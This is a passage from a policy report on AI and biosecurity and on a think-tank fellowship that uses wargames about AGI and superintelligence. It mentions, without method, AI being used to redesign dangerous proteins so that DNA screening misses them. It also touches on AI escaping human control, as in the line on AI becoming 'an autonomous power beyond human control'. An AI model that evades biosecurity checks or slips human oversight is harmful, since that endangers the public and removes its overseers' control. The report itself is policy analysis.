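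Biologists disagree about how much this matters. Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, thinks current tools let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways but can't invent a new one from scratch, and that anyone using them still needs access to laboratory supplies. He rejects the view that a superhuman AI will invent a virus that ends civilization. He also rejects the view, which he attributes to the virus-design researchers Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, that the problem is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best humans can do.

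Kaelber calls the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the cornerstone of defense against AI-enabled threats, which is close to what the Council has wanted all along. If he is right, denial keeps most of its value. Vaccines and drugs developed for a family of viruses would often be a useful start against an altered virus from that family, though alterations meant to defeat existing drugs would make them less effective.

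His view could soon be outdated, however. Allison Berke of the RAND Corporation told Pappas that nobody knows whether a full viral design capability would follow the first signs of one within a year or within six months. It is also unclear whether a model needs data on a specific dangerous virus or could develop the capability from general data on viral genomes, which would be much harder to control.

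The screening of DNA orders is currently the most vulnerable defense. Companies that make DNA compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences. In 2025 researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs failed to flag them. Software patches have reduced the problem. The longer-term remedy is to screen for what a sequence might do as well as what it resembles. Screening is still voluntary for many suppliers. In June 2026 an open letter signed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and others called for the law to require it.

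Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham, and colleagues would intervene earlier by limiting access to the most dangerous training data, much as safety levels restrict who may handle Ebola. Berke's impression is that US lawmakers are waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act. In *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026), however, Steph Guerra urges the country to build layers of defense before anyone proves that such weapons work.

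### Faster detection and treatment

AI also helps biodefense and fits the Council's strategy well, because the continuous genetic sequencing that Parthemore and Weber wanted produces far more data than people can read. The Bipartisan Commission expects AI to find unusual patterns across human, animal and plant health records. The Commission would also use AI to design countermeasures and to work out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate.

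Sequencing of this kind is well suited to detecting unfamiliar agents. The UK Health Security Agency leads a British program, mSCAPE, that analyses all the genetic material in a sample, so scientists don't have to decide beforehand which pathogen to look for. According to Gavi's article, the program could detect an AI-made virus for the same reason it could detect a new natural disease, although it wasn't designed for that purpose.

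Treatment is harder to speed up. A COVID-19 vaccine took 11 months to reach approval, and only about one of those months was spent getting a candidate ready for trials. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would therefore have saved about a tenth of the time. Most of the remaining months were spent on testing, and manufacturing and distribution took even longer. AI may help choose better candidates and plan trials, but it can't speed up volunteers' immune responses.

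Attackers can also adopt AI faster than defenders, because they can download an open model and start work, while defenders need laboratories, hospitals, contracts and trained staff before the model is of much use. The Commission warns that the country should establish datasets, test facilities and experts before a crisis. Over the next few years, AI therefore seems more likely to weaken denial than to strengthen it, unless governments spend much more than they do now.

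### Deterrence by resilience

Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center argue in *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) that AI advice, AI design tools, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories are giving new actors capabilities that only state programs used to have. They call the old strategies of denial and punishment both "increasingly insufficient" and propose replacing them with a single system that covers prevention, detection, attribution, readiness, response and recovery.

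Its stated purpose is to reduce adversaries' confidence that biological misuse will "succeed, scale, or produce a strategic advantage", which is deterrence by denial under another name. Much of what Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose for detection and response resembles the Council's own recommendations, including wastewater monitoring, sequencing that works on any pathogen, and vaccine platforms that manufacturers can adapt to new diseases.

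Some of their proposals fix weaknesses in the Council's version. They want an early-warning trust fund with automatic emergency money, so that funding depends less on how recent the last crisis was. They also propose a reserve of private laboratories, computing power and factories that the government could call on in an emergency. It is modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines commit planes to the military. The reserve resembles the switchable production facilities proposed at the Council's 2019 workshop, but a standing arrangement with working companies might last longer than the government's earlier plants did.

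The two plans differ more in scale and in who would be in charge. Parthemore and Weber thought denial required no significant new programs and gave the Pentagon a leading part. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a new national institute, emergency response teams, a biosecurity staff in the health department to coordinate the rest of government, and an industrial policy to reduce dependence on Chinese drug ingredients. They also put more weight on attribution, and would turn a research program that looks for signs of genetic engineering into a permanent service, which would strengthen punishment as well as defense.

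The largest addition is prevention. They propose federal rules for AI models and automated laboratories above set thresholds of computing power and biological capability. Developers would have to test for biological risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. DNA suppliers would have to screen customers and orders. The Council has no known position on most of these proposals, so it would be wrong to say that it disagrees.

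The Belfer plan also deals better with AI in its approach to prevention. Early warning and vaccines deter only people who care whether they will fail, and AI uplift adds attackers who may not. Rules on models and DNA orders can stop even these attackers by keeping an attack difficult to attempt. They would do less about open models already in circulation, which anyone can run without the developer's oversight. Kaelber doubts that chatbot safeguards would hold back biological threats much in any case, because the most important design tools are specialised. Checks on physical materials are therefore the more dependable part of the plan, since even a perfect digital design is harmless until somebody makes it.

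## The Converging Risks Lab and its training project on advanced AI

The Converging Risks Lab has a project devoted to AI, which is a side issue in most of the Council's biological work. In autumn 2025 the Lab invited security professionals to apply for a fellowship on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The project applies an approach to AI that the Council first used on climate change and nuclear risk.

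### How the Lab works

The Lab uses research, analysis and foresight to apply the founders' idea of handling connected risks together. Foresight here means describing several plausible futures and asking what a government would need in each, without assuming any one of them will happen.

According to the Center for Climate and Security, experts from all three of the Council's institutes wrote a report under one of the Lab's programs on how deforestation and poor land use cause instability within and between states. The Lab also hired a fellow to develop foresight tools and lead a study of the long-term consequences of using nuclear weapons. The Council's staff and Woodwell, a climate research organisation, examined how climate change could affect crops, flooding and sea level in nuclear-armed North Korea. An online *Project summary* describes this as one of five such regional studies, which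 the partners used to brief congressional staff and government officials.

### From climate change to nuclear risk

The Lab's best-documented subject, climate and nuclear affairs, predates the Lab. The Center for Climate and Security started a program on the subject in 2016 and set up an expert working group with Janne Nolan's Nuclear Security Working Group, according to the Center's *Working Group on Climate, Nuclear, and Security Affairs Report One* (2017). Cause IQ lists the resulting project under the Lab.

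The argument starts with energy, because a government that wants to cut emissions may build nuclear power stations. Each one adds a site to keep safe and material to guard. Some of the know-how can also serve a weapons program, which may make neighbours suspicious. The danger is greater where a country is already under strain. In 2017 the Center for Climate and Security named South Asia, the Middle East, the South China Sea, and Central and North Africa as potential crisis regions where climate, security and nuclear risks combine. A flood or drought there could damage a plant or cut off its cooling water while the government is busy with food shortages and unrest.

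The Center for Climate and Security's *Connecting Nuclear and Climate Policy in the Biden Administration* (2020) argues that using nuclear power and giving it up would both have a profound effect on nuclear safety, security and the spread of weapons. One likely reason giving it up would matter is that countries that stop building reactors lose influence over the standards other suppliers follow.

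Climate change can also raise nuclear risk even if no new reactors are built. *The global responsibility to prepare for intersecting climate and nuclear risks* describes how climate change could worsen political and economic disruption and weaken global institutions. A Lawfare account of one of the working group's meetings quotes a warning that a future war over water would be nuclear.

Each of these links is plausible, but together they are not a forecast. Parthemore, who co-chaired the working group, said that nobody knows for certain how the climate or nuclear energy will develop, so the United States should map the risks and opportunities of every outcome. Such mapping is most useful for finding precautions that make sense in many futures, such as safer reactor designs and better security at plants, and less useful for deciding how much to spend on this danger compared with others.

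### The AGI project

The Lab runs the AGI and National Security Convergence Project with the Future of Life Institute. The Institute contributes its work on educating policymakers about AGI, and the Lab contributes its experience teaching national security leaders through exercises. The project's main known activity is a fellowship. The details come from the Council's call for applications, *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship*, as reposted on a careers website. Searches did not find the Council's own page.

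The call gave this tentative schedule:

| Planned date | Activity |
|---|---|
| November 12–13, 2025 | Opening dinner and first scenario exercise |
| November 17 and December 15 | First and second course meetings, online |
| January 12, 2026 | Third meeting, in person |
| February 9 | Fourth meeting, online |
| March 9 and April 13 | Fifth and sixth meetings, in person |
| May 7 | Closing scenario exercise |
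| July 16 | Two matrix games, followed by a dinner |

Each course meeting was to last 90 minutes, with required readings, guest experts and open debate. The meetings would total nine hours over five months, leaving much of the teaching to the exercises. The two scenario exercises were to cover different plausible futures for AI and AGI, including their military use. The matrix games were to cover escalation involving superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people.

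The Lab wanted people with roughly ten or more years' experience, though this wasn't a strict requirement. Applicants could come from diplomacy, defense, law, science, Congress or any level of government. They didn't need to know much about AI, but they had to be US citizens and able to attend events in Washington. The Council said later rounds would admit people from other countries, and hoped the fellows would stay in touch as a professional community.

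### What is known to have happened

All these dates have passed, but there is little public evidence of what took place. The best sign that the fellowship went ahead is in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, a list of people in another organisation's program. It describes Michelle Parker, a former US diplomat who is now director of AI at the humanitarian network NetHope, as "a Fellow in AI and National Security" at the Council. Her background fits the call closely, so she was probably in the first cohort, although the list doesn't name the fellowship. It also includes Kevin Cutright, a retired Army officer whose work at the Council is on how generative AI affects human judgment. He could be a fellow or a member of staff.

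Searches found no list of participants, no report on the exercises or games, and no call for a second cohort. The Council may have published some of this on its own site, or it may have kept the discussions private so that serving officials could speak freely. A similar program has been more open. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) introduced 26 mid-career members, chosen from more than 100 applicants. Publishing names would let outsiders see which agencies the Lab's training reached, though not whether it worked.

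### How a matrix game works

A matrix game has few rules. Each player takes a role, such as a head of government, and announces an action, its intended effect and the reasons it should succeed. The other players give reasons why it might fail. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) explains that the umpire then sets a probability of success and rolls dice to decide the result. University XP describes a simpler classroom version in which the umpire weighs the arguments and decides without dice. The call for applications does not specify which version the Lab chose.

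Suppose the player for one country tries to get a rival to admit inspectors to its largest AI data center. She argues that the rival needs her country's chips and that its own allies support inspections. The rival's player answers that the inspectors could steal the AI model, and that his government believes it is months away from a decisive lead. The umpire puts the chance of success at 30 percent and rolls a ten-sided die, on which a 1, 2 or 3 means that the rival agrees. The die shows 8, so the rival refuses, and the next player has to take that refusal into account.

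This format suits superintelligence because nobody has the data to write detailed rules for it. Players can try any move they can defend, and must state their reasons aloud. But the outcome depends heavily on the umpire. Turnitsa notes that when umpires rule mainly on their own expertise, their opinions and biases can affect the results.

### What the games can show

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) distinguishes wargames that teach from wargames that answer a research question. The Lab's wargames were mainly for teaching. Panda and Reddie argue that when people play a game only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why the players reach their decisions, so they consider the discussion afterwards essential. A fellow might find that nobody in the government has clear authority to shut down a military AI system, or that two agencies each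 expect the other to warn an ally. Such gaps are worth fixing however unlikely the scenario is.

A game can't measure how likely its ending is. Suppose war breaks out only if four contested moves all succeed. If the umpire gives each move a 50 percent chance, war follows in about 6 percent of games. At 70 percent each, it follows in 24 percent. Two sensible umpires could easily differ by that much over a technology that doesn't yet exist, and that difference alone would make war about four times as frequent in the game. Playing for one afternoon isn't enough to estimate even these frequencies, let alone the real risk.

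Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as government leaders and company executives while advanced AI develops. They highlighted the destabilising effect of AI races and the need for international cooperation. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), companies in the game often emphasised safety to governments while neglecting it internally, and governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes turned to military action. These patterns recurred with different players, which makes them a more serious warning than the results of a single session. But the game itself may partly produce them, because it gives people competing roles and a limited time to win.

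Players may also be more willing to escalate than real leaders. Panda and Reddie observe that governments publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, and that wargames seem to show the same tendency. The Irregular Warfare Center warns that repeated AI-run simulations can make unlikely escalation seem normal to planners. Fellows who have twice watched a crisis end in war could form a similar impression unless the discussion afterwards corrects it.

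Superintelligence poses a particular problem for these games because people have to play it. A person playing a superintelligent system can only propose moves that a person can think of, and the umpire can only judge them by human standards. If the AI is instead a tool that a government's player controls, the game assumes that people can control it. The games are therefore likely to reveal more about how governments would behave under pressure than about how a superintelligent system would.

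The plan included a scenario exercise at each end of the course, which could help show whether the training works. If the two exercises were similar and the Lab kept notes, it could check whether fellows asked better questions in May than in November. Some of any improvement would come from practice, and the Lab would need a comparison group to know how much.

### A partner that campaigns

The Future of Life Institute has a strong position on the subject of the games. Its *Our Position on AI* (2024) supports a pause on frontier AI experiments and a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence. On October 22, 2025, nine days after applications for the fellowship closed, the Institute released a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence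 Ban* (2025) reported. The statement also required strong public support before the ban is lifted, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). On February 9, the day planned for the fellowship's fourth meeting, the Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation.

A partner with these views could influence the exercises without telling anyone what to conclude, by helping to choose the starting situation, the roles, the guest speakers and the umpire. If a game opens with an uncontrollable superintelligence, players cannot explore whether AI would become uncontrollable, and they will probably decide that somebody should have stopped it earlier. Fellows with little background in AI would be the least able to notice the assumptions in the scenario.

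There are also good reasons to involve the Future of Life Institute. Its *AI Convergence* sets out its work on how AI could worsen nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber threats, which is close to the Lab's field. Few security organisations have worked on superintelligence for as long, and AI companies, the other obvious source of expertise, have money at stake. Other security bodies have also chosen to involve it. *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* (Verman and Karlen, 2026) describes a survey of national security practitioners that the Institute for Security and Technology ran with the Future of Life Institute.

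It isn't known who wrote the Lab's scenarios, or whether the Future of Life Institute paid for the project. The Institute's *2025 Grants* describes no matching award, but the page covers only some of that year's grants. The partnership seems reasonable for a training course if fellows know the partner's position and hear from people who reject it. The partnership would be a bigger problem if the Council later used the games as evidence for a policy. The Lab could address most of the concern by publishing the scenarios and the umpire's rulings, and by running one game in which AI progress stalls.

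### A report with a similar name

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) is the Federation's own report, and the Lab's fellowship was a separate project. The two are easy to confuse because the report has the same phrase in its title and the same partner, and Yong-Bee Lim, formerly of the Lab, led the project behind it. The Future of Life Institute gave the Federation $1.5 million for an 18-month study, according to the Federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). More than 300 people attended the workshops. The Federation also held a forum on AGI at the US Capitol in September 2025, which its *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) summarises.

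The Lab set out to train a small group of people, while the Federation wrote advice that anyone can read and criticise. The Federation treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, and argues that AI may raise all three at once. If each rose by 25 percent, the risk would nearly double (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.95). The formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation, because nobody has measured these quantities for AI. The Federation also notes that threat and vulnerability are hard to separate if poor oversight lets an AI system become a threat in its own right.

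The report also offers some evidence on how far the Future of Life Institute's money determines a partner's conclusions. It describes three views of AI: that it is overhyped, that it is a powerful but normal technology, and that it may become an autonomous power beyond human control. It relies mainly on the second and third. Its five groups of recommendations cover testing, controls on models, careful use in institutions, stronger defenses and resilience, but do not include a ban on superintelligence. The funder and the Federation did already share some views. Jon Wolfsthal, who led the Federation's global risk work for part of the project, signed the October statement, according to Hardin.

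The Federation of American Scientists recommends asking whether an AI policy treats people, people working with AI, or AI systems themselves as the relevant actor. The Lab's fellows could usefully ask the same question before a matrix game begins, because whoever assigns the roles has already decided which of these count as actors.
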